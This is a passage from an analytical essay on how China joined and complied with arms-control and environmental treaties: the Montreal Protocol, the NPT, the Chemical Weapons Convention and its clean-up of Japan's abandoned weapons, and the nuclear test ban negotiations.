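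*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought chemical samples from Chinese suppliers online and had them tested. The group found CFC-11 in ready-mixed ingredients for rigid foam, and estimated that China had emitted 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes of it a year between 2012 and 2017. It suggested a commercial motive. China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and begun to phase out the legal foaming chemical in 2013, and the price of that chemical had risen. Small foam makers could save money by going back to the banned CFC-11.

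A 2019 study in Nature used atmospheric measurements to identify a rise in emissions from eastern China. Yang attributes over half of the unexpected emissions to China. Much of the rest remains unexplained, partly because few stations monitor the air over Africa, South America and other parts of Asia.

In July 2018 the Chinese delegation told the other treaty members that the campaigners' report contained "baseless accusations", but accepted the Nature study as serious science. The government then sent inspectors to 1,172 companies between August and October. They found CFC-11 in products from ten companies and discovered two secret production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them. In November the delegation admitted that China's system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak". The government ran a second national inspection campaign in 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors, offered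 rewards to informants, and raised the penalties in 2024.

Yang infers from the small size of the secret plants that there had been no widespread return to CFC production, but this is hard to reconcile with the estimates. Thirty tonnes is a tiny fraction of 10,000 tonnes a year, so either the inspectors missed most of the producers or those producers had stopped before the inspections. Atmospheric measurements are better evidence that the campaign worked. A third Nature study, in 2021, reported that emissions from eastern China had fallen, and the treaty's scientific panel judged that the world had avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

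The members never formally found China in breach. There is no sign that the state organised the production, and the government acted within months of the first report. Still, its quota and registration system had missed thousands of tonnes a year for about five years, and outsiders discovered the production.

### HFCs and the shrinking Fund

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older coolants, do not harm ozone but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 brought them under the protocol. China helped prepare the amendment. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing HFCs, and that September to open formal negotiations. Developed countries had to begin cutting in 2019, but China obtained a later schedule. It had to freeze its production and consumption of HFCs by 2024 and must cut them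 by 10 per cent by 2029. China accepted the amendment in June 2021, and it took effect for China that September.

HFC-23 is the most difficult of these gases to police, because factories produce it as a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22. They can burn it, but this costs money and yields nothing to sell. An earlier carbon credit scheme paid factories so well for burning HFC-23 that some made more of it on purpose. The Chinese government then subsidised its destruction until 2019.

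Scientists have since measured more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reports can account for. Yang describes China as a main suspect because of its large industry. In 2024 the United States proposed a decision on the gas, China responded with its own draft, and the members agreed on a compromise. The gap had not closed when the members met in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. The Secretariat's account of the meeting does not attribute the excess to any country, so the excess is a reason to doubt the reported figures but does not show that China broke its commitments.

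The same meeting set the Fund's budget for 2027–2029 at $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. China has adopted a national plan to cut its HCFC production and use by 97.5 per cent by 2030 and to meet the 2029 target for HFCs, according to Climate Cooperation China. In 1996 its government said it would comply "provided sufficient funds are made available". The next few years may show whether China's compliance still depends on that funding.

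### Money, trade or industry

Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive", and the order of events supports them. The treaty included trade restrictions from 1987, but China still refused to join. At the London meeting that created the Fund, China announced that it would. The grants also explain why firms with no foreign customers switched chemicals. Most foam makers sold only within China, so a trade ban gave them little reason to switch.

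The trade threat still mattered. The ban on exports to non-members would have begun in 1993, so staying out was about to become much more damaging just as the offer of money arrived. The two pressures came so close together that no one can confidently separate their effects. The Ministry of Light Industry's arguments show that trade concerns had persuaded one powerful part of China's government to support membership before the fund existed.

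India faced the same trade restrictions and had the same offer of money, but it was still outside the treaty when China joined. Pfluger attributes the difference to domestic interests. Chinese exporters and the environment agency both expected to gain from membership. In India, most users were small, scattered firms, the environment ministry saw only costs, and politicians feared dependence on foreign chemicals. The money and the trade threat eventually brought India in.

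China took much longer to accept the treaty's later rules on methyl bromide, a pesticide. It did not ratify the 1992 amendment that first covered the chemical until April 2003, even though it could not receive full funding for alternatives until it ratified. Zhao and Ortolano report that the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed ratification because they feared it would hurt farming and tobacco growing, and that the government wanted to test the alternatives in Chinese soils and climates first. China had accepted the loss of CFCs when its industries could see a replacement and others would pay for the change. Farmers had no proven replacement for methyl bromide, and the prospect of funding did not prevent a delay of about ten years.

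## Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1991–2002

When China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991, its leaders were still trying to end the isolation that followed the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Western governments had shunned them, and Japan had suspended much of its aid. China was also losing its strategic value to the United States. Since the 1970s, the United States had played down its quarrels with China because both governments feared the Soviet Union, which was now collapsing.

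Nuclear exports had also become a more serious matter. After the Gulf War in early 1991, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member of the NPT and open to inspection. That spring, American newspapers reported that China was building a research reactor in the Algerian desert without safeguards. The Chinese government replied that it had agreed to the project in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA, and Algeria soon promised to admit the agency's inspectors. According to Medeiros, Chinese officials had given the State Department a copy of the contract in late 1988, but the office that received it did not tell the rest of the government. The reports still hurt China in Congress, where Senator Joseph Biden called it a "rogue elephant" and wanted to tie its trade status to its weapons exports.

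### Why China joined

France and China were the only recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. In June 1991 France announced, without telling Beijing beforehand, that it would join, which would leave China alone. Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials in 2000 and 2001, argues that the French decision affected only the timing of China's. He dates the internal debate to 1987 or 1988 and gives several reasons why the old objections had weakened:

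- The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to cut their arsenals, so it was harder to argue that the superpowers' arms race had to stop first. This mattered especially to the Chinese military.
- More developing countries had joined, including Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia. China could no longer easily reject the treaty on their behalf.
- Some Chinese analysts thought the treaty would help to keep Japan and Taiwan from getting the bomb.
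- China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and Washington had made NPT membership a condition of selling them.

Officials looking back ten years later had some incentive to present the decision to join as carefully considered. But China sent observers to the NPT review conference in August 1990, so its interest in the treaty came before the French announcement. That visit doesn't show whether China would have joined without the crisis of 1989, and Medeiros himself treats the wish to escape isolation as the immediate cause.

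The occasion of the announcement supports his argument. Premier Li Peng announced on 10 August 1991, during a visit by Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu, that China had agreed in principle to join the treaty. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China since the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and Japan supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would attach no conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*.

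The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) reported that Chinese legislators approved the decision on 29 December. China acceded on 9 March 1992. The American depositary list for the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives 17 March because it records only documents deposited in Washington. France, whose decision to join had threatened to isolate China, did not accede until 3 August, five months after China.

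### What China accepted

China joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state and did not have to give up any warheads or limit its arsenal. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reported a dramatic expansion of that arsenal in 2023. Inspectors could still visit only the civilian plants that China chose to offer.

The new legal duties concerned what China did for other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state "in any way to assist" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons. Article III forbids any member to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Both articles cover help to states outside the treaty as well as to members, so they applied to help for Pakistan, which had not joined but counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state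 under the treaty.

The treaty contains no list of forbidden goods, sets no penalties, and does not require members to pass export-control laws. Each government therefore had considerable room to decide what its duties covered, and China and the United States soon disagreed about those duties.

China's accession statement, translated in the notes to the American depositary list, kept much of the old criticism. It called non-proliferation a step towards the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and "not an end in itself". The countries with the largest arsenals should halt testing, production and deployment first and make drastic cuts. It then proposed that:

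- all nuclear-weapon states promise never to use nuclear weapons first;
- they promise never to use or threaten to use them against countries or zones without nuclear weapons;
- they support nuclear-weapon-free zones;
- every state withdraw the nuclear weapons it had deployed abroad;
- the major space powers stop developing weapons for space.

China had already made the first two promises on its own and had no nuclear weapons abroad, so most of these measures would have constrained other governments. China proposed them without making them conditions of joining, so it could accept a treaty it had called a fraud and still object that the treaty was unequal. The statement also declared Taiwan's signature and ratification of the NPT void, but the United States continued to regard the authorities on Taiwan as bound by the treaty.

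### The extension of 1995

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its members met in New York in April and May 1995 to decide how long to extend it. The United States and most other nuclear powers wanted it to last indefinitely. Many developing countries preferred a fixed term of 5 to 25 years, because they could then threaten not to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament.

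China had nuclear weapons but had long spoken for states without them. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen called for a "smooth extension" of the treaty, either indefinitely or for fixed terms of at least 25 years. He also asked for a decision by consensus and for regular reviews, which the developing countries wanted. In a statement on 5 April, shortly before the conference, the People's Republic of China (1995) repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. It added a promise to seek help through the Security Council for any such state attacked with nuclear weapons.

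Accounts of what Chinese diplomats did next differ, even within one scholar's work. Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, wrote that they worked behind the scenes to build support for indefinite extension among the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc. In his dissertation a year later, he wrote that China neither obstructed nor actively supported the American campaign, that it is unclear how far China used its influence with developing countries, and that it backed indefinite extension once that looked likely to win. The later account is more cautious and safer to rely on. China could have strengthened the case for a fixed term and chose not to, but there is no good evidence that it changed other governments' minds.

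The result also suited China. The members agreed by consensus to extend the treaty indefinitely, which kept the ban on new nuclear-weapon states, including among China's neighbours, and set no date for China's own disarmament.

China was more openly helpful at the next review conference, in 2000. It had frozen arms control talks with Washington after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but Chinese and American officials still met in Beijing in March 2000 to prepare for the conference. The conference produced the first agreed final document since 1985.

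### Pakistan and the ring magnets

China's hardest test of compliance was Pakistan, its close partner against India. A nuclear-armed Pakistan would be harder for India to dominate. In the 1980s, according to intelligence reports collected by the Congressional Research Service, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two weapons. This help didn't break the NPT because China had not yet joined, but it created contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists that were difficult to end. In 1993 the director of the CIA said it was unclear whether China had ended them.

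Some of China's nuclear trade with Pakistan was legal. On 31 December 1991, two days after the Chinese legislature approved NPT membership, China's state nuclear corporation signed a $500 million contract to build a power reactor at Chashma. Pakistan agreed to safeguards on the reactor, which was all the treaty required. Most other suppliers were stricter. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not yet joined, required buyers to accept inspection at all their nuclear plants.

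The sale of ring magnets is much harder to defend. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese company reportedly delivered 5,000 of them to the laboratory at Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. The magnets were for the bearings that support a centrifuge's spinning tubes, and the order was worth about $70,000. On 17 April 1995, during this period, the People's Republic of China (1995) submitted a national report to the NPT conference. It said that China had "strictly abided" by the treaty, had never exported equipment for enriching uranium, and sold nuclear goods only under safeguards.

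After the Washington Times revealed the sale in early 1996, the Chinese Foreign Ministry denied it, but officials at the nuclear corporation admitted that a subsidiary had sold the magnets. According to Medeiros, Chinese diplomats argued in talks with the Americans that the magnets were not on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods, which China had not accepted anyway. That argument could be a defence under Article III, which covers specially designed equipment, although the magnets were custom-made. It does not address Article I's broader ban on assisting a weapons programme "in any way".

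The diplomats also said privately that they had not known of the sale, which is believable given how China controlled exports at the time. Its unpublished rules covered major nuclear items but not dual-use goods, and they carried no penalties. The agency that was supposed to police the industry answered to the corporation that profited from exports. Medeiros found that the same official often held senior posts in both.

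American law required sanctions if the Chinese government had "wilfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's programme. Sanctions could have stopped $10 billion in official loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. For about three months Washington approved no new loans of this kind while the two sides negotiated. The administration then said it had no evidence that China's central government had wilfully helped, and imposed no sanctions. Because American firms stood to lose so much from sanctions, this finding is only weak evidence that the central government had not wilfully helped.

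In return, on 11 May 1996, China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under safeguards. The announcement did not define "assistance", but American officials said that private assurances expressly covered ring magnets. The pledge applied to any goods a company wanted to send to a plant like Kahuta, which closed the gap that Chinese diplomats had relied on.

### Iran and the American agreement

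The United States asked China for more than the NPT required in Iran's case. Iran belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors had found no violation there. American officials believed that Iran had a secret weapons programme, and they wanted China to stop even safeguarded nuclear trade with it. Qian Qichen told them in April 1995 that no international rule forbade such trade.

China nevertheless gave up several nuclear projects in Iran, usually when it had something to gain in Washington. In 1992 it dropped the sale of a 20-megawatt research reactor just before a close vote in Congress on China's trade status. In September 1995 Qian said that China had suspended a contract for two much larger power reactors. China blamed technical or financial difficulties, and this may have been partly true. But in 1992 American officials had expected the research reactor sale to go ahead if Congress put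 conditions on trade.

China made its largest concession to activate a 1985 agreement with the United States that would let American companies sell it nuclear technology. The agreement had gone unused for more than a decade because Congress required the president to certify China's conduct first, and successive presidents would not do so. Washington set four conditions in 1996 and 1997, and China met them.

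| American condition | China's response |
|---|---|
| End help to Pakistan's weapons programme and unsafeguarded plants | Extended the 1996 pledge to rule out any exchange of nuclear weapons information |
| Join a multilateral export-control group | Joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 |
| Control nuclear and dual-use exports | Issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and dual-use regulations in June 1998 |
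| Curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran | Cancelled the two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant, and promised no new projects |

The export regulations were a lasting change because they bound companies as well as diplomats. They introduced licences and penalties and used the same control list as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to China's report to the 2000 NPT conference (United Nations, 2000), the regulations forbid any help to facilities without IAEA safeguards.

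The promise on Iran was harder for China to make. Chinese officials considered the trade lawful, Iran was an important source of oil, and some in the military and the arms industry opposed the ban as an empty concession. President Jiang Zemin accepted the ban at his summit with President Bill Clinton in October 1997. Clinton then gave Congress the certification, and the agreement came into use in 1998. Access to American reactors is very unlikely to have been the main reason, since China was already scaling back its nuclear power plans and had bought none by 2002. Medeiros concludes that Jiang wanted a successful summit and a better relationship with Washington.

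China appears to have kept the promise. It finished two small projects that the Americans had accepted, and the CIA's regular reports to Congress from 1997 to 2001 found no breach. In early 1998 American intelligence learned that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in uranium conversion. When Washington complained, Chinese officials investigated and stopped the sale. The company had been willing to make the deal despite the ban, but the government now had the rules and the will to prevent it.

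But the ban was a bilateral pledge, and Medeiros found that Chinese leaders saw such pledges as dependent on good relations with the United States. China's duties under the NPT do not lapse when those relations worsen.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's hidden nuclear programme had shown that inspectors could miss a great deal if they saw only the material and plants a government declared. The IAEA therefore drew up an Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can ask to visit more places. China signed its version in 1998 and completed the domestic legal steps in early 2002. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says China was the first nuclear-weapon state to do so.

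China accepted only some of the measures that the agency asks of states without nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor describes its protocol as "partial". Because the treaty allows China to keep its nuclear weapons, the extra reporting is useful mainly for tracing what China has supplied to other countries. Those supplies had caused most of the trouble with China's record since 1991.

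## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the weapons Japan left behind, 1992 to today

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva finished in 1992, bans a whole class of weapons for great powers and small states alike. It lets any member demand a search of a suspected site in another, whereas the nuclear inspectors China admitted could visit only the plants it offered to open. China helped write the convention and signed it on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature. Japanese forces had used poison gas in China during the war of 1937–1945 and left large numbers of chemical shells behind, so China also came to the talks with a claim against Japan.

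### What the convention demands

Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else to do so. They had to declare their stocks and production plants and destroy the weapons by April 2007, ten years after the convention took effect. The members could extend this deadline by up to five years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks the work. Fourteen states declared 97 production plants between them, and by August 2025 they had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

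The convention also covers civil industry, because many ingredients of poison gas have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into ink and dyes as well as mustard gas. Three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by the danger they pose and their usefulness to industry. Companies tell their own government which chemicals they make or handle, and the government passes the data to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the plants. In 2025 they made 200 visits in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

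The notice that a government receives depends on the kind of inspection:

| Inspection | Notice | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Plants handling chemicals on the second schedule | 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant | 96 hours |
| Plants making chemicals on the third schedule, and other chemical plants | 120 hours before inspectors reach the plant | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors enter the country | 84 hours |

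A challenge inspection begins when one member accuses another of a breach and names the place to search. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within twelve hours by a three-quarters majority. Once the inspectors reach the country, the government must let them inside the site within 108 hours. The government may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and negotiate which rooms they enter, a procedure called managed access. The accuser may ask to send an observer, but the accused state can refuse. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

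### China's objections and what it obtained

The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors be allowed to go almost anywhere at short notice, and that the inspected country have no right to refuse. Chinese negotiators feared that an accuser could use such searches to spy on military sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. They wanted stronger protection against abuse and a larger role for the Executive Council.

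The final text gave them part of what they wanted. Managed access protects military secrets, and the council can stop an abusive request for a search. But that takes 31 votes, so China cannot block a search alone, the way it can veto action in the UN Security Council. Under the text, no country has to accept more than 20 routine inspections a year at plants making third-schedule chemicals and other chemical plants combined. That limit most benefits countries with very large chemical industries.

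China also objected to the export controls on chemicals that Western governments coordinated through the Australia Group, an informal club of suppliers that China has never joined. China argued that a state which accepted the convention's inspections should not face a second set of barriers drawn up by a private group. Article XI of the convention forbids members to keep trade restrictions that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" under it, and requires them to review their export rules. The Australia Group's members kept their controls, arguing that these were compatible with the convention because it also forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons.

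When China signed the convention, it attached a declaration that members should not abuse challenge inspections and should abolish all export controls inconsistent with the convention. The declaration did not change China's duties, and China still objects to such controls. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, urged "certain states" to stop restricting the peaceful use of chemical science.

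### Who must destroy an abandoned weapon

China's most distinctive gain was a set of rules on abandoned chemical weapons. The convention defines these as weapons that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other state's consent. Governments agreed the Geneva Protocol, the first general ban on using poison gas in war, that same year.

China needed the rule because another clause in the treaty requires every member to destroy the chemical weapons it owns and any in a place under its control. Under that clause alone, China would have had to dig up and destroy Japan's shells at its own expense. In February 1992 it gave the Geneva conference a paper on weapons that "a foreign state" had abandoned in China. The paper put the number still to be destroyed at about two million. Chinese diplomats argued that the state that had left the weapons should deal with them.

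The final text included that principle. Each member must destroy the weapons it abandoned in another member's territory and must supply "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources", as quoted in Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view*. The state where the weapons lie must cooperate but doesn't have to pay.

As with the ozone fund, other countries pay for work in China, but here Japan pays the whole cost because it left the weapons there.

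The words "without consent" left room for a dispute. Some people in Japan maintain that Japanese troops handed the weapons over to Chinese forces at the surrender, in which case they would not count as abandoned. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times calls this a false claim made to evade responsibility. Japan's government settled the point between the two states in 1999 by accepting in writing that Japan was the abandoning state.

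### The search of the Yinhe

In the summer of 1993, the United States publicly accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients of mustard gas and nerve gas, to Iran. China had signed the convention but not ratified it, the convention was not yet in force, and there was no agreed procedure for testing the claim. American warships and aircraft followed the ship around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month, while US diplomats tried to persuade Gulf governments to let it dock for a search.

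The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the ship was carrying stationery, metals and machine parts, to be unloaded at Dubai and sent on to Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). President Jiang Zemin told visiting American congressmen that the ship carried no banned chemicals, and China offered to let inspectors check the cargo at Dubai, The Independent reported. The search eventually took place at Dammam, in Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials led the search of some 600 containers, with Chinese inspectors taking part and American experts present. On 4 September the State Department admitted that the search had found no evidence of either chemical, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

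Accounts differ on how the Americans came to be wrong. In recollections published by ADST (2018), an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, an American diplomat said that customs officials in Singapore had supplied a cargo list showing the suspect container. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, told the Stanford University News Service that he had learned from sources in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs had barred their export. Hua did not name his sources. If he was right, the American intelligence described a real plan that Chinese officials had already stopped, which would explain both why the Americans were confident and why the search found nothing.

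China demanded a public apology and compensation and called the United States a "self-styled world cop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States described the affair as "unfortunate".

China was already suspicious of inspections before the Yinhe incident, and had warned against their abuse when it signed the convention seven months earlier. The incident gave Chinese officials a concrete example of what they feared, because a stronger state had made a confident accusation, backed it with warships and been wrong. But the search also helped China, because inspectors from a third country cleared the ship in front of the accuser's own experts after Chinese denials had failed to do so. China later ratified the convention, which includes challenge inspections, and it repeated its warning about abuse when it signed the nuclear test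 ban in 1996.

### Ratifying four days before the deadline

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the convention at the end of December 1996, but the government did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, four days before the convention entered into force. The United States deposited its ratification the same day, one day after the Senate had voted for it. The timing suggests that China did not want to commit itself before the United States did, though it does not prove this.

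The date mattered because a state that ratified by 29 April was an original party. At their first conference, in May 1997, the members elected the first Executive Council and began to settle detailed inspection rules. Only members could vote or sit on the council, and only their citizens could become inspectors. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, ratified in November and missed those first votes. A state that stayed out for long would also have lost trade, because from April 2000 members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. China had faced a similar trade threat under the Montreal Protocol.

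In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros count China's ratification of the convention as the second time it agreed in a multilateral treaty to limit its own weapons under verification. The first was when it signed the test ban. They link the ratification, like China's entry into the NPT, to the effort to repair its reputation after 1989.

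How much China gave up is less certain. It declared no stockpile of chemical weapons. It did declare former production plants, so it had once had a programme, and it had to let inspectors verify that the plants were gone. By its own account, China gave up only the option of making such weapons in future. That is a smaller sacrifice than destroying an arsenal, but inspectors can check it, unlike China's promises on germ weapons.

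### Digging up the shells at Haerbaling

China and Japan signed a memorandum in July 1999 in which Japan accepted its duties as the abandoning state and promised to destroy all the weapons. China agreed to let Japan do so on Chinese soil, which Shen calls an enormous concession to a Japanese request. The arrangement also spared both countries the danger of shipping corroded, leaking shells across the sea.

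Nobody knew how many chemical weapons Japan had left behind. China put the number at two million, while Japanese surveys in the 1990s pointed to about 700,000. Both governments believed that most were at Haerbaling, a site near Dunhua in the north-eastern province of Jilin, where Chinese authorities had gathered and reburied shells in the 1950s. OPCW (2017) put the number buried there at 330,000. The rest are scattered, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry says Japanese chemical weapons have been found at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and regions. It puts casualties since the war at over 2,000, based on what it calls incomplete statistics.

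Work at Haerbaling began slowly. Japan started destroying weapons there in December 2014 and had got through 23,800 by March 2023, according to a Japanese paper published by OPCW (2023). New chambers with twelve times the capacity of the earlier one of the same type came into use in October 2022. The totals for the whole of China have since risen quickly:

| Date | Items found | Items destroyed |
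|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | about 76,300 | over 53,500 |
| End of 2023 | over 118,000 | 88,000 |
| September 2024 | over 127,000 | over 105,000 |
| 17 October 2025 | 170,762 | 133,659 |
| 31 January 2026 | 174,417 | 149,378 |

The figures for 2019 and 2024 come from OPCW (2019) and OPCW (2024). The figures for the end of 2023 come from Japan's Cabinet Office, as the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in July 2026. The October 2025 count is in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), and the latest count is in OPCW's March 2026 statement.

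Japan destroyed about 800 items a month between May 2019 and September 2024, and about 2,700 a month from then until January 2026. At that point, about 25,000 of the items already found had still not been destroyed, which would take less than a year at the latest rate. Finding and recovering the remaining shells is now harder than destroying them. Crews have yet to finish digging in several places, including Jiamusi and Mudanjiang, and they have trouble detecting weapons under water.

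### Four deadlines

Under the convention, Japan should have finished destroying the weapons by 2007, or by April 2012 with the longest permitted extension. In February 2012 the Executive Council approved a further plan, which gave Japan until 2016 for most sites and until 2022 for Haerbaling. In October 2022 it approved another, which runs until 2027. China counts 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022 as missed deadlines. Japan did miss those dates, but since 2012 it has worked under schedules that the council adopted and China helped prepare, so it is difficult for China to treat the delay as a simple breach.

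Japan may well miss a fifth deadline. It intends to finish by November 2027, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that more than 100,000 shells may still be in the ground. Crews recovered about 3,400 items a month between September 2024 and October 2025, and at that rate 100,000 would take about two and a half years. However, the newspaper does not date the estimate, and the true number could be much lower or higher.

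Japan's spending on the project has fallen. Japan reported a 6.8 per cent drop in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). The Chinese delegation said the budget fell by another 22 per cent in 2026, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Both outlets are owned by the Chinese state, though the first figure comes from Japan's own report.

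China also wants Japan to provide accurate information about burial sites and to treat soil and water that the shells have poisoned. The demand for information has a firm basis in the convention, which obliges an abandoning state to supply what it knows. Japanese records may not contain much more, since many documents on chemical warfare disappeared or were burned after the war. The demand for soil treatment has a weaker basis, because the convention requires Japan to destroy the weapons but does not expressly require it to clean the land around them.

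The issue has become part of a wider quarrel between China and Japan. Shen raised the delays in destroying the shells in the same passage as the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan and what he called Japanese "neo-militarism". In November 2026 diplomats from more than 40 countries attended a meeting that his delegation held on the delays at the members' annual conference. The OPCW's leaders have been more even-handed. In November 2025 the then director-general praised the "continued commitment" of both governments, and in March 2026 he said that nobody should declare the destruction of chemical weapons complete while any remained in China. The convention gives China a permanent forum for pressing Japan over the war and inspectors who publish the numbers, so China has its own reasons to support the OPCW's authority.

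### Inspections in China and the remaining doubts

Shen told the council in March 2026 that China had received more than 540 OPCW inspections of its chemical industry, with "zero outstanding issue recorded". That is about 19 a year since 1997. Inspectors also made 14 visits to check the Japanese weapons in the year to November 2025. The number of visits is good evidence that China lets inspectors in. The claim of a clean record rests on China's word, because the OPCW keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. Routine inspections also cover only plants that a government has declared, so only a challenge inspection could test a suspicion of weapons work at a secret site.

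American suspicions of China have continued since it ratified the convention. In 1996 the Congressional Research Service noted concerns that China was maintaining chemical weapon programmes. Concern later shifted from old stocks to new research. In its compliance reports of the early 2020s, the State Department said it could not certify that China was meeting its obligations, because Chinese scientists were studying toxins and drug-based agents that could have military uses. Some of these drugs act on the central nervous system, as fentanyl does. Research on them can have medical uses, and the public reports did not show that China had made a weapon. Member states did not agree until December 2021 that police use of such drugs in aerosol form is inconsistent with the convention. The United States has never requested a challenge inspection in China, although the convention gives it that right.

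China has opposed giving the OPCW wider powers. In 2018 the members voted to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, inspectors there had established only whether an attack took place. China argues that naming the culprits exceeds the convention's mandate. In March 2026 Shen objected to making the arrangement permanent and called for investigations to return to "the framework of the Convention".

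## Signing the nuclear test ban without ratifying it, 1994 to today

When talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, China was developing new warheads and still needed to test them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had set no limit on its arsenal, and by its own account it had no chemical weapons to destroy. A test ban, by contrast, would end work that Chinese weapons scientists wanted to continue. China's decision to sign is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that it joins only agreements that require it to give up nothing.

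### What a small arsenal loses

By the time it stopped, China had carried out one nuclear test for every 23 American ones and every 16 Soviet ones.

| State | Nuclear tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |

The dates and China's total come from Gill and Medeiros. The other totals are the usual published counts, which vary slightly depending on how joint tests are counted. Britain had tested no more than China, but unlike China it had a partner to work with. It had exchanged warhead designs with the United States since 1958 and held more than half its tests in Nevada.

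A country needs nuclear tests mainly for new warhead designs, because it can build more copies of a proven warhead without testing again. Chinese engineers wanted smaller, lighter warheads for mobile and submarine-launched missiles, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than missiles at fixed sites. Shrinking a warhead leaves less margin for error, so its designers have more reason to test it.

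Computer simulation can replace some testing, but designers check their models against the results of past tests, and the United States had conducted over a thousand. The ban also permits experiments that set off explosives around small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. The United States was spending heavily on both methods. According to Gill and Medeiros, Chinese strategists and weapons scientists worried that the American lead would grow, especially if the United States also built missile defences that could stop a Chinese retaliatory strike.

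### The bargaining in Geneva

China could have blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Medeiros writes that the Chinese and American positions at first looked irreconcilable.

China wanted the treaty to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to dig canals or release natural gas. Its delegates argued that developing countries should not give up a technology that might prove useful. But a device for moving earth works much like a weapon, so the exemption would have let China keep gathering weapons data. China gave way in June 1996. In return, the treaty lets any member raise the issue at a review conference, normally ten years after the treaty takes effect. Work on an exemption can begin only if the conference agrees by consensus, so China effectively gave up its demand.

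China also wanted the nuclear powers to promise in the treaty never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States would not give up that option, which it considered part of its protection of allies. China dropped the demand in the negotiations but repeated it in its signing declaration. It had already made the promise unilaterally in 1964, so abandoning the clause did not affect its security.

The dispute over intelligence mattered more. The treaty set up an international network of stations to detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. The United States also had its own satellites and seismic stations, and wanted to use their data to justify demanding an inspection. China wanted only the international network to count, because a technically stronger state could use its own data to single China out for political reasons. The search of the Yinhe in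 1993 had shown Chinese officials how wrong American intelligence could be.

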